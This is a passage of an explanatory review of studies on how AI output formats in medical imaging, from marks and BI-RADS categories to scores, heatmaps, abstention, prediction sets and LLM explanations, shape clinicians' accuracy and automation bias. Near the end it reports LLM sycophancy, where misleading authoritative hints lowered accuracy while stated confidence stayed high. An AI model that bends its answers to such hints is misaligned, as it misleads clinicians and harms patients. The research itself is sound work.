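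The threshold greatly changed how often a ring was correct. The paper reports a range of about 34% to 94%, depending on the threshold and on how common targets were. These figures seem to count one patch per display; counting all six gives about 7% to 59%. Either way, the threshold made surprisingly little difference to the observers, though with only 12 of them the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

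The third experiment used asterisks instead of rings and added a display that left weak signals unmarked but coloured the rest by strength. This display also outperformed the yes-or-no marks (p = 0.036) and did not differ clearly from grading every patch (p = 0.139). A product could therefore keep its threshold and get most of the benefit by colouring its existing marks by strength, without adding any to the image.

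The experiments probably favoured the graded signal more than hospital conditions would, and even so its advantage was modest. The simulated CAD's information was independent of the colours the observers could see, so the best strategy was to add the two. An AI that reads the same radiograph as the radiologist gives overlapping evidence, and the radiologists in Agarwal's study seem to have counted such evidence twice.

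### "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely"?

If a product shows only a category, the category's wording may matter. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested this with 152 non-experts from a university participant pool. Each looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of which had a cancer added by image editing. A message beside the image flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal mammograms. The message gave no location, so it could not draw attention to one part of the image and away from the rest.

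Two groups saw the message "Cancer Present", and the other two saw "Cancer Likely". In each pair, one group saw no message beside the remaining mammograms, and the other saw the matching negative, "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

The group that saw "Cancer Present" on flagged images and nothing on the others missed the fewest cancers (p = 0.02 for the difference among the four groups). False alarms did not differ (p = 0.83). Participants who saw a message on every image missed more cancers overall than those who saw one only on flagged images (p = 0.007), and the gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider for them. Patterson and Kunar had expected an explicit "absent" message to discourage people from searching.

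"Cancer Present" also widened the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers, although it gave a higher d′ than "Cancer Likely" (p = 0.03). Both results are possible because the software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers, and people who follow the flags more closely detect more of those 20 but miss more of the other 10. With software that flagged fewer cancers, the definite wording could do more harm than good.

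Patterson and Kunar recommend clinical testing of the label "Cancer Present", shown only on suspicious mammograms. The evidence that it works better than "Cancer Likely" is weak. Averaged over all conditions, the two wordings did not differ clearly in missed cancers (p = 0.19). One "Cancer Likely" group also missed more of the cancers that the software flagged than of those it did not, and the researchers could not explain why. If that result was a fluke, it made "Cancer Present" look better by comparison.

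Both messages also overstated the chance of cancer. Of the 110 flagged mammograms, 20 (18%) had cancer, and few people would call an 18% chance "likely". Each participant saw only one of the two messages, so the experiment compared two wordings of a category and didn't test a graded signal. A graded version would have used "present" for strong signals and "likely" for weaker ones. No group worked without the software, so it is unclear whether participants missed more unflagged cancers than they would have unaided.

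### When the category is wrong

Mammography has a standard scale of categories, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Categories 1 and 2 mean that the radiologist found nothing or only something benign, and the woman returns to routine screening. Category 3 means "probably benign", with at most a 2% chance of cancer, and usually leads to an early follow-up. Categories 4 ("suspicious") and 5 ("highly suggestive of malignancy") usually lead to a biopsy. Category 4 covers risks from 2% to 95%, so radiologists often divide it into 4a, 4b and 4c.

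In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
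|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists then chose the wrong category more than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. This is roughly what would happen if they followed 80% of suggestions whether or not they were correct, though some of their wrong answers may not have matched the suggestion. They were also more easily swayed than the other groups when the AI suggested too high a category.

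All 50 readings came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the figures also don't carry over directly to hospitals, because the system was simulated. The figures don't isolate the effect of a category alone, either. Images of the interface published with RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show that it could also display a heat map, which the radiologists could turn off.

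A wrong category may be harder for an expert to detect than a wrong mark. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the marks but only 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without them. They could check the marked blood vessel, whereas a BI-RADS suggestion that is one step too high gives a reader nothing as specific to check. The comparison is loose because the aneurysm result comes from only 30 ratings per experience level in each condition.

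Dratsch told RSNA that showing the system's confidence, for example a probability for each category, could help reduce automation bias, but his experiment did not test this. If the AI gave category 4 a 51% probability and category 3 a 47% probability, a radiologist would know that its suggestion was very uncertain. But the probabilities would not warn the radiologist if the AI gave a wrong category a high probability.

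A risk estimate can also sway experts' decisions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw estimates that were sometimes wrong. Wrong estimates did not clearly reduce the accuracy of the trainees' BI-RADS categories, but they did worsen the trainees' decisions about what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees had chosen the right category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. Trainees chose a wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. Experiments that record only the category, as Dratsch's did, could therefore underestimate how much the AI influences care.

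### Cases near a boundary

Suppose the threshold for "abnormal" is 50. The software gives two patients nearly identical scores, 49 and 51, but the radiologist sees one labeled "normal" and the other "abnormal."

This sharp jump is useful to researchers. Many hospitals calculate early warning scores from patients' vital signs and alert staff when a score crosses a threshold. Patients just above and just below the threshold should be similar, so a jump in their outcomes at that point measures the effect of the alert. This method, called regression discontinuity, works only because an alert can lead staff to treat nearly identical patients differently. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) warns that repeated scoring complicates the method. If researchers use each patient's highest score, that score may have been recorded after an earlier alert changed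 the patient's care.

Adding levels makes each jump smaller but creates more boundaries. With five equal bands, scores of 49 and 51 would both be "moderate", but 59 and 61 would now be in different bands. How much this matters depends on whether the patient's care changes at the boundary. Patients in 4a and 4b will usually both have a biopsy, so an AI that confuses the two does limited harm. Confusing 3 with 4a could lead to a needless biopsy or a delayed diagnosis.

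A scale with several levels gives experts some choice, because they can decide which level is high enough to act on. This choice affected how radiologists compared with the AI in *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*. Nine radiologists graded breast ultrasound images on the BI-RADS scale, and the researchers calculated sensitivity and specificity with the threshold for a positive result set at 4a, 4b or 4c. The senior radiologists had an advantage over the AI only at 4a or 4b.

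A display can also show both the category and the score. Gommers and colleagues tested one that did, according to Healthcare in Europe. It classed one examination as "very high risk" because the examination's highest-scoring region scored 80 or more. With the score also shown, a radiologist can see that an 81 only just qualifies. They compared this display with no AI, so their results don't show whether the scores added anything to the category.

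### "The model defers to you"

A developer could instead add an "uncertain" category for scores near the threshold, or have the software withhold its answer, which is called abstention or selective prediction. The expert then gets no help on those cases, which may be numerous. In Milch's study, the intermediate band included more than a quarter of the women.

Researchers often estimate the benefit of abstention by combining the AI's answers, where it gives them, with experts' unaided decisions on the remaining cases. This assumes that experts who know the AI has withheld its answer decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

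The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of them. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so every patient required three separate decisions. The clinicians handled three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each condition from 0 to 100, on a bar that ran from "unlikely" to "likely". One group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of all the wrong predictions and a few of the right ones. The results below cover only the predictions that the system would withhold.

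| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI. But clinicians missed as many needed treatments when the AI deferred as when it gave a wrong answer, a statistically significant increase over working alone. For a patient with pneumonia, a missed antibiotic may be worse than an unnecessary one.

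Before they could continue, clinicians in this group had to confirm that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should assess it themselves, so simple ignorance doesn't explain this result. Jabbour and colleagues think that some may still have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent. The AI also kept showing its scores for the other conditions, and a clinician who has just seen "likely" next to heart failure may think less about pneumonia. If so, abstention could work better in tasks with a single question, where there are no other scores to see. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which this kind of deferral did reduce the harm from wrong AI output.

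Experience with decision support tools may also help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among the 78 who had. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to formally test differences between subgroups.

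The experiment favored abstention in one respect, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A hospital's software would have to choose based on the AI's uncertainty, so it would still show wrong predictions that had low uncertainty. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) included such cases in a small study of five medical experts, who saw an AI's classification of a blood cell together with an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with 12 of 30 wrong classifications. The uncertainty score was low for half of those 30, which encouraged the experts to agree.

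### Lists of possible diagnoses

An AI can list several plausible diagnoses instead of naming one. A prediction set is such a list, built to contain the true diagnosis at a stated rate, such as 95%. The usual method is conformal prediction. In a simple version, the developer takes patients with known diagnoses whom the model did not train on, and records the score the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis. The developer then sets a cutoff that 95% of those scores meet or exceed. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis that scores at or above the cutoff. The set may contain one diagnosis in a clear case and four in a doubtful one, so its length shows how uncertain the model is.

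*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains an example set, {B, D} at 95% confidence, as a 95% probability that the disease is B or D. This natural reading can be wrong for a particular patient, because the method guarantees 95% only on average across patients. If five cases in six are easy and their sets contain the true diagnosis 99% of the time, the sets for the hard cases could contain it only 75% of the time and the average would still be 95%. The guarantee also holds only if new patients resemble those the developer used to set the cutoff. A higher confidence level makes the sets longer.

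A prediction set also depends on a threshold, so it loses information in the same way as a category. Diagnosis B might have a probability of 90% and D only 6%, but the set lists both without showing the difference. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) compares sets with calibrated probabilities and argues that the best way for a person to use a set is not well defined. For example, a doctor might think disease A is most likely and then see the set {B, D}. With probabilities, she could work out how far to revise her opinion. The set shows only that A fell below the cutoff, so she has to decide whether to rule A out or just consider it less likely.

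The sets can also be longer than experts would make them. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* tested three ways of building sets with three models that classify cervical cells, and compared the AI's set for each image with the labels that several experts considered plausible. The AI's sets reliably contained the correct label but often included unlikely ones. Measuring only how often the sets contain the correct label would not reveal this fault, because adding a label to a set never lowers that rate.

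## Which format does best when the same AI output is shown in different ways?

An experiment on labels and one on scores usually use different AIs, images and readers, so comparing their results does not show which format is better. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a 2024 review, lists one program that was trained on 220,680 images and displayed its three most likely diagnoses, and another that was trained on 8,012 images and displayed probabilities or similar images. If doctors did better with the first program, the reason could be its larger training set rather than its display format.

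A fairer test is to show clinicians the same AI's results in several forms. *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) did this with chest radiographs. *Observer performance and eye-tracking variations as a function of AI output format*, a 2025 conference paper, describes a similar test on chest radiographs for COVID-19. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used X-rays of arms and hands. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) used mammograms, and *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) used photographs of skin lesions.

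| Study | Participants | Cases | AI displays | Outcome | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 10 radiologists, 2 of them trainees | 140 chest radiographs | Text; text and score; text, score and overlay | Only text alone raised the AUC | 25 seconds per image |
| Rainey and colleagues | 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers | 21 examinations, 3 per person | Heatmap, then diagnosis with a percentage | Accuracy rose only after the diagnosis | Fixed order |
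| *Observer performance and eye-tracking variations as a function of AI output format* | 5 radiologists and 3 residents | COVID-19 chest radiographs | One word; probability graph; heatmap; heatmap and graph | Very few decisions changed | Most decisions were right without AI |
| Jungmann and colleagues | 4 radiologists | 200 mammograms with a suspicious mass | Heatmap, then heatmap with answer and certainty | Accuracy rose by 2.8 points with everything shown | Four readers and a fixed order |
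| Tschandl and colleagues | 302 people, most of them dermatologists | 1,412 images of skin lesions | Probability of each diagnosis; one probability of malignancy; similar images | Only probabilities for each diagnosis raised accuracy | The task suited one display better than the others |

### Text, then a score, then an overlay

Tang's team used a commercial Annalise.ai program that can report 124 findings on a chest radiograph. The radiologists had to detect lung nodules and masses. Tissue samples had confirmed nodules on 81 of the radiographs, and CT scans had confirmed that the other 59 were normal. The radiologists waited four weeks between readings.

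The first display gave the AI's finding in words, the second added a confidence score, and the third also marked where the finding was on the image.

| Display | AUC | Difference from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | |
| Text | 0.87 | +0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Text and score | 0.77 | −0.05 (p = 0.46) |
| Text, score and overlay | 0.80 | −0.02 (p = 0.66) |

Text alone was the only display that clearly improved on unaided reading. This is surprising, because the other two displays included the same text and the radiologists could have ignored the rest.

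The radiologists' AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.77 when the score was added, then rose slightly when the overlay was added too. They never saw text and an overlay without a score, so the results don't show whether that format would have helped or harmed. Bernstein and colleagues tested a label with a box and no number, and their radiologists missed fewer cancers with the box, though practice may explain that.

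The AUC rose by 0.05 with text and fell by 0.05 with text and score, but only the rise was statistically significant, according to the p-values in the table. The margin of error must therefore have been several times as wide for the display with the score. Perhaps the radiologists all gained a little from the text but reacted differently to the score, with some improving and others getting much worse. If so, few of them would have had an AUC close to the average of 0.77.

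The p-values also come from comparisons with unaided reading, so they don't establish that text was better than the fuller displays. Some or all of the seemingly large gap of 0.10 between text and text with a score could be due to chance, because the margin of error is so wide.

If the score did harm, it was probably on images where the AI had found something, because Tang and colleagues showed the score and overlay only for positive results. All three displays looked the same when the AI found nothing. On a positive image, a radiologist who reads "nodule" and then a low number may take the number as a sign of doubt and dismiss a real nodule. But a score that separated real nodules from false alarms should have helped more than it hurt. So this explanation requires that the scores separated them poorly or that the radiologists misread the scores, and the AUCs can't show which.

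### Does a fuller display take too long to read?

Time pressure is another possible explanation. The radiologists had 25 seconds per image, and one limitation listed in the study is that this may have kept them from making full use of the more complex displays. A radiologist shown only text can read the finding and spend the remaining time on the lungs, but one shown all three elements also has to interpret the score and compare the overlay with the image underneath. In the eye-tracking study of three radiologists described earlier, plain boxes alone were associated with about five extra seconds per chest radiograph.

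The eye-tracking results for COVID-19 radiographs support the same conclusion. The eight readers tended to take longer with more complex displays, such as a heatmap with a probability graph, and they looked back and forth more often between the radiograph and the AI output. Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Radiology*, a guide to working with AI results, warn that such extra mental work can reduce the benefit of an AI that performs well.

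The time limit may not fully explain Tang's results. The overlay gave the radiologists more to look at, but the AUC was 0.03 higher with it than with text and score alone. A difference that small could be chance, so it is weak evidence against the explanation. Repeating the study without a time limit would be a stronger test. Radiologists in a hospital have no fixed cutoff, although a long worklist also pressures them to work quickly.

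The number of items on a display doesn't reliably predict how long people take to answer. In Tschandl's experiment, they took an average of 4.6 seconds when shown seven probabilities, 5.2 seconds when shown only one, and 16.5 seconds when shown similar images. People can quickly see which of seven numbers is highest, but comparing a patient's lesion with a set of photographs takes more effort. They opened fewer of the photographs as the experiment went on.

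In the COVID-19 study, the extra reading time mostly didn't lead to better decisions. After readers saw the AI output, about 1% of their decisions on whether COVID-19 was present changed from wrong to right, and fewer than 1% changed from right to wrong.

The four formats may still differ in how good they are, because most of the readers' decisions were right without AI, which left little room for any display to improve them. The result also concerns only whether the disease was present, while the one-word display gave its severity as "normal", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". A reader who moved from "mild" to "severe" after seeing that word would not be counted as having changed a decision, although the change could matter for the patient. The paper concludes that format can affect both decisions and efficiency, but its results support the claim about efficiency much better.

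### A heatmap first and a diagnosis second

Radiographers take X-ray images, and in the UK some also report on them. Rainey and colleagues recruited 94 student and qualified radiographers online in 2021. Each assessed three examinations chosen at random from a set of 21, nine of which showed an abnormality. The AI had performed well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21, the same number someone would get right by answering "no abnormality" every time.

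For each X-ray image, participants first decided whether they could see an abnormality, then answered again after seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap. After all the images in the examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis, "pathology" or "no pathology", with its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final answer. The table shows how often they were right at each stage.

| Examinations | No AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis and percentage |
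|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, students | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Abnormal, qualified radiographers | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |
| Abnormal, average of the two groups | 65.9% | 57.6% | 72.4% |
| AI right, all participants | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong, all participants | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

On abnormal examinations, average accuracy fell after participants saw the heatmap (p = 0.015) and rose after they saw the diagnosis (p = 0.013). Qualified radiographers ended 16 points above their starting accuracy, while students ended 3 points below theirs. The size of this difference is uncertain because the final figures come from only 40 decisions by qualified radiographers and 64 by students.

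Everyone saw the heatmap before the diagnosis and its percentage, so the last column shows their combined effect, and we can't tell from it whether a diagnosis with a percentage helps on its own. Part of the rise could be recovery from the confusion the heatmap caused. People who saw the diagnosis alone might have done better than 72.4%, or worse if the heatmap helped them judge the diagnosis.

The question also changed between stages, because participants gave their first two answers for each image separately but their last answer for the whole examination. A fracture that is invisible from the front can be obvious from the side, so the last answer should have been easier even without AI. Rainey and colleagues asked participants for a new answer after they had seen all the images again but before they saw the AI's diagnosis. That answer would have been the right baseline for measuring the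 effect of the diagnosis, but the researchers left it out of the analysis.

Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points between the first and last answers where the AI was right, and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong. Seeing more images cannot fully explain this, because it should have improved accuracy in both cases, so participants must have followed the AI's diagnosis to some extent. Where the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points, compared with 4.3 for qualified radiographers.

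The percentages could not have helped participants much in spotting the AI's mistakes. In one examination with an abnormality, the AI answered "no pathology" with 99.3% confidence. Of the three other answers the paper illustrates, two were right (83.6% and 97.0% confidence) and one was wrong (65.2%). A participant who used the percentages as intended would therefore have trusted the 99.3% error more than any of the other three answers. One confident mistake doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated, but an AI that is right on 57% of examinations should seldom report more than 80% confidence.

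The low accuracy throughout also limits what the study can show about professional practice. Participants used whatever device they had. Of the 94, 40 used a phone and only three used a diagnostic workstation.

### The same order with mammograms

Jungmann's study in Munich had better viewing conditions but a similar problem with the order in which the formats were shown. Four radiologists judged whether 200 breast masses were benign or malignant. All the masses were in BI-RADS category 4, and biopsies had shown that 99 were malignant. The radiologists first answered without AI, then saw a heatmap, and then saw the AI's answer and its certainty beside the heatmap. They could change their answer after each step.

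| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| Heatmap | 76.3% | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Heatmap, answer and certainty | 79.3% | 76.2% | 77.8% |

Each radiologist correctly classified about five or six more of the 200 masses with the full display than without AI (p = 0.045). The heatmap alone had no significant effect (p = 0.839).

The figures for the heatmap can't all be right. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the number of malignant and benign cases, so it has to lie between them, but the reported 75.3% is below both. With the sensitivity and specificity in the table, accuracy would be about 76.5%, and the heatmap would account for roughly half of the total gain. But the paper also reports that 55% of the changes radiologists made after seeing only the heatmap were wrong, which would mean a slight loss in accuracy.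 The evidence that the heatmap contributed nothing is therefore weaker than the p-value suggests.

The design of this experiment may also have made the heatmap look useless. The radiologists knew more information was coming, so they may have waited for the AI's answer before changing their own. Jungmann and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend varying the order in future studies. They also cropped each mammogram to the area around the mass. A heatmap can normally help by showing where to look, but here the cropping had already done that.

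The heatmap could still have helped the radiologists judge the mass, but it didn't match the way they work. Its colour lay mostly along the edge of the mass, while the radiologists were looking for features such as asymmetry and distortion. They found the heatmap unintuitive at first but grew more comfortable with it during the session.

All four radiologists said that the AI's answer and its certainty both affected how much they trusted it. They reported changing their minds when the AI was 70% to 80% certain and the heatmap looked plausible. The certainty was the model's own uncalibrated score. Because the answer and the certainty appeared together, the 2.8-point gain could have come from the answer alone.

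### Seven probabilities, one probability or similar images

Tschandl and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. Their participants came from 41 countries and included 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. They had to choose among seven diagnoses for each skin lesion, of which three, including melanoma, were malignant and four were benign. They first answered without help and then with one of four kinds of support:

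- the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- the AI's probability that the lesion was malignant
- images that the AI judged similar, with their known diagnoses
- the share of people in an earlier study who had chosen each diagnosis

Showing the AI's seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. This gain (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 15.2 points) was the clearest benefit in any of the five studies. Showing the single probability or the similar images did not improve accuracy.

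The single probability had little chance of improving this score. A dermatologist who sees an 84% probability of malignancy has reason to worry, but can't tell from it whether the lesion is melanoma or one of the other two malignant diagnoses. Doctors it prompted to switch from a benign diagnosis to the wrong malignant one would still get no credit, although in a clinic they might order a biopsy that the patient needs. The researchers suggest that a single probability could suit a decision such as whether to take a biopsy.

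Their data give some support for this. When participants saw the single probability and switched between benign and malignant diagnoses, they did so at an average of about 17%, not 50%. Nobody had told them which cutoff to use or how accurate the AI was. The lower cutoff caught more cancers and was closer to the best one by a standard measure that adds sensitivity and specificity. A low cutoff is sensible because missing a melanoma is usually worse than removing a harmless mole.

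The similar images had a different problem. They gave no diagnosis, so participants had to work one out by comparing the lesions. In an experiment described earlier, physicians reading chest radiographs also did worse with a similar case than with boxes when the AI's advice was correct. The AI did name a diagnosis in that experiment, which suggests that the difficulty of comparing images also matters. The skin lesion researchers tested only one layout of similar images and note that other designs may work better.

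Participants also improved when shown the seven percentages from the earlier human readers. This suggests that the benefit came partly from a display that covered every possible answer, not only from the AI.

The doctors may have benefited from learning the AI's top diagnosis rather than from the probabilities themselves. The list of seven probabilities also showed which diagnosis the AI ranked first, and when participants changed their minds, they almost always switched to that one. The experiment can't separate the two effects because no group saw only the name of the top diagnosis. The participants' accuracy with AI was also almost the same as the AI's own average of 77.7% across the seven diagnoses, so they might have scored about as well by copying its first choice every time.

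The numbers did seem to matter, and they gave participants information that a name alone would not have. Participants were more likely to switch to the AI's first choice when the AI gave it a much higher probability than their own diagnosis, and less likely when the two probabilities were close. They tended to keep their own diagnosis when the AI ranked it second or third.

### What happened when the probabilities were wrong

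This sensitivity to large gaps also meant that the display could mislead participants. In a second experiment, 155 participants again saw seven probabilities, but for some images the researchers moved the highest probability from the correct diagnosis to a random wrong one. The median participant's accuracy rose 9.5 points with unaltered probabilities and fell 6.3 points with altered ones. The most experienced doctors were susceptible too. The altered display would have looked most convincing on images where the AI had originally been most confident in the correct diagnosis.

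The researchers did not test the same errors with the other displays, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different format would have done less harm. A display that people mostly ignore, such as the similar images, might well mislead them less, but it also helps them less.

The effect of the probabilities also depended on who was using them. In the first experiment, the least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, while the experts changed 14.7%. The experts gained about 13 points on cases where they had been unsure and nothing on cases where they had been confident. An answer counted as confident if it was faster than that person's average, so some of the "unsure" answers may have been slow for other reasons. Still, the best format for beginners could easily differ from the best format for specialists.

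### Does any ranking of formats survive?

Clinicians usually gained most when the display directly answered the question they had to decide, though the evidence doesn't support a complete ranking of formats. Tang's radiologists gained most from text naming a finding, and Tschandl's dermatologists from a probability for each diagnosis they could choose. The radiographers and the Munich radiologists also improved after they saw the AI's answer, but the fixed order makes those two results less reliable.

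A saliency map without an answer did worst in the two studies that showed one before the diagnosis, but this isn't evidence against every coloured overlay. Trainees in the experiment by Hong and colleagues found more abnormalities when a heat map was added to an outline and a number. That heat map marked detections, whereas the radiographers saw a saliency map from a model that was wrong on 9 of 21 examinations.

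Numerical displays don't consistently do better or worse than other formats. Tang's radiologists had a lower AUC when the display added a score to the text, while Tschandl's participants gained more than 13 points from a display made up entirely of probabilities. These results don't necessarily conflict. With a set of seven probabilities, a doctor can compare diagnoses by their order alone, without knowing what 60% means in absolute terms. With a single score beside the word "nodule", the radiologist has nothing on the screen to compare it with, and so has to know what counts as high for that program.

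Adding more information to the display had no consistent effect. Hong's trainees did best with the fullest display, but Tang's radiologists did no better with it than when reading alone. Tang imposed a 25-second limit, which Hong did not, and most of Tang's readers had more experience than Hong's trainees. The studies also used different programs, so it is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered.

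A ranking by average accuracy could also mislead readers about safety. The displays that gave a direct answer improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so their value depends on how often the AI is wrong. Tang's AUC combines all cases and so doesn't separate the two effects. Bernstein's team showed the same planted errors under different displays, but the study was small and always showed the boxes last. No large, balanced experiment has yet shown which format leads experts to follow the fewest wrong answers.

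### The display that radiologists prefer

Eight of the ten radiologists in Tang's study preferred the display that combined text, score and overlay, but it did not improve their AUC. Only the text-only display did, and at most two of the ten liked it best. In Royal Melbourne Hospital's *Artificial intelligence changes the way radiologists read scans*, Elaine Lui, the study's last-listed author, warned against designing displays simply around what users prefer.

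The Munich radiologists showed a milder version of the same gap. Three of the four valued the heatmap for checking the quality of the AI's work, even though it had not significantly improved their accuracy. Only two of the four thought the AI had improved their performance.

Trust can also fall while accuracy rises. The radiographers became more accurate overall with the AI's diagnosis, but their trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5. This was probably reasonable, because the AI they had seen was wrong almost half the time. A falling trust rating is therefore a bad reason to reject a display, just as a high preference rating is a bad reason to adopt one.

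Preference and performance don't always diverge. Hong's trainees did best with the display that most of them preferred.

Radiologists may have good reasons for wanting more than the text. An overlay shows them which shadow the software has marked, and they need a location to write a useful report or explain a finding to a surgeon. An AUC for detecting nodules doesn't measure these benefits. A hospital could reasonably choose a display that gives slightly less accurate results in a test if it saves work later, but it would need to measure that saving too. Radiologists' preferences can show what information they want, but not whether it will improve their decisions. Most of Tang's ten radiologists chose a display that had not helped, even after using all three.

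## What happens when the AI gives its answer and reasons in words?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can give a radiologist a diagnosis and reasons for it in full sentences. The radiologists in Tang's study also read text, but their program scored its findings and used words to represent those scores. An LLM generates its answer word by word, so "likely" need not correspond to any score.

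An expert can judge an LLM's confidence from a stated number, from words such as "probably", or only from how fluent and detailed the reasons are. None of these necessarily reflects how accurate the answer is. Even "90% confident" is often just text that a model can write without calculating how often such answers are right.

### Does the wording match the accuracy?

Hedged wording works only if the software uses it roughly as the expert understands it. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people agree closely enough on the numerical meaning of five phrases ("very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely") to support standard scales for doctors and intelligence analysts.

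LLMs can use such phrases differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probabilities behind the phrases that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, used on science questions.

| Phrase | Average probability |
|---|---|
| "Pretty sure" | 100% |
| "Confident" | 84% |
| "I think" | 71% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "I'm confident" | 65% |

Here, "almost certain" was a slightly weaker claim than "I think", though most people would take it as much stronger. The questions were not clinical and newer models may choose their words differently, so a radiologist couldn't use these figures to translate an LLM's phrases into probabilities.

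Many LLM answers contain few hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Harsha and colleagues in which LLMs' stated confidence averaged 94%, however good their explanations were. It also cites Jackson and colleagues (2025), who found that LLMs were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A missing hedge may therefore reflect how someone phrased the question.

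Stated confidence can also stay high when a question misleads the model. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* added misleading hints to cases involving the mouth and jaw, which made the LLMs less accurate. When the hints carried authority, the LLMs' stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

### A plain answer, a list or step-by-step reasons

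Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three ways of presenting an LLM's answer. In late 2025, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from a public quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis instead of choosing from the quiz's options. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

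- no AI (24 radiologists)
- a single diagnosis from GPT-4, with little or no explanation (24)
- GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification (30)
- GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis (23)

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its accuracy here is out of date. The researchers left its mistakes in the advice. They also used a different prompt for each format, so GPT-4's diagnosis for the same patient sometimes varied between formats. In the table, the ranges cover answers with both correct and incorrect explanations, and the figures for the list refer to the first diagnosis listed.

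| | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | +5.0 points (p = 0.150) | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points (p = 0.446) | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | +12.2 points (p = 0.001) | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% |

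Step-by-step reasoning was the only format that clearly improved on working without AI. It also beat the plain answer by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the list by 9.7 (p = 0.004). Its lead over the list can't be due to length, since both averaged about 200 words. Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have shown which one worked best.

### Did the reasons help radiologists catch errors?

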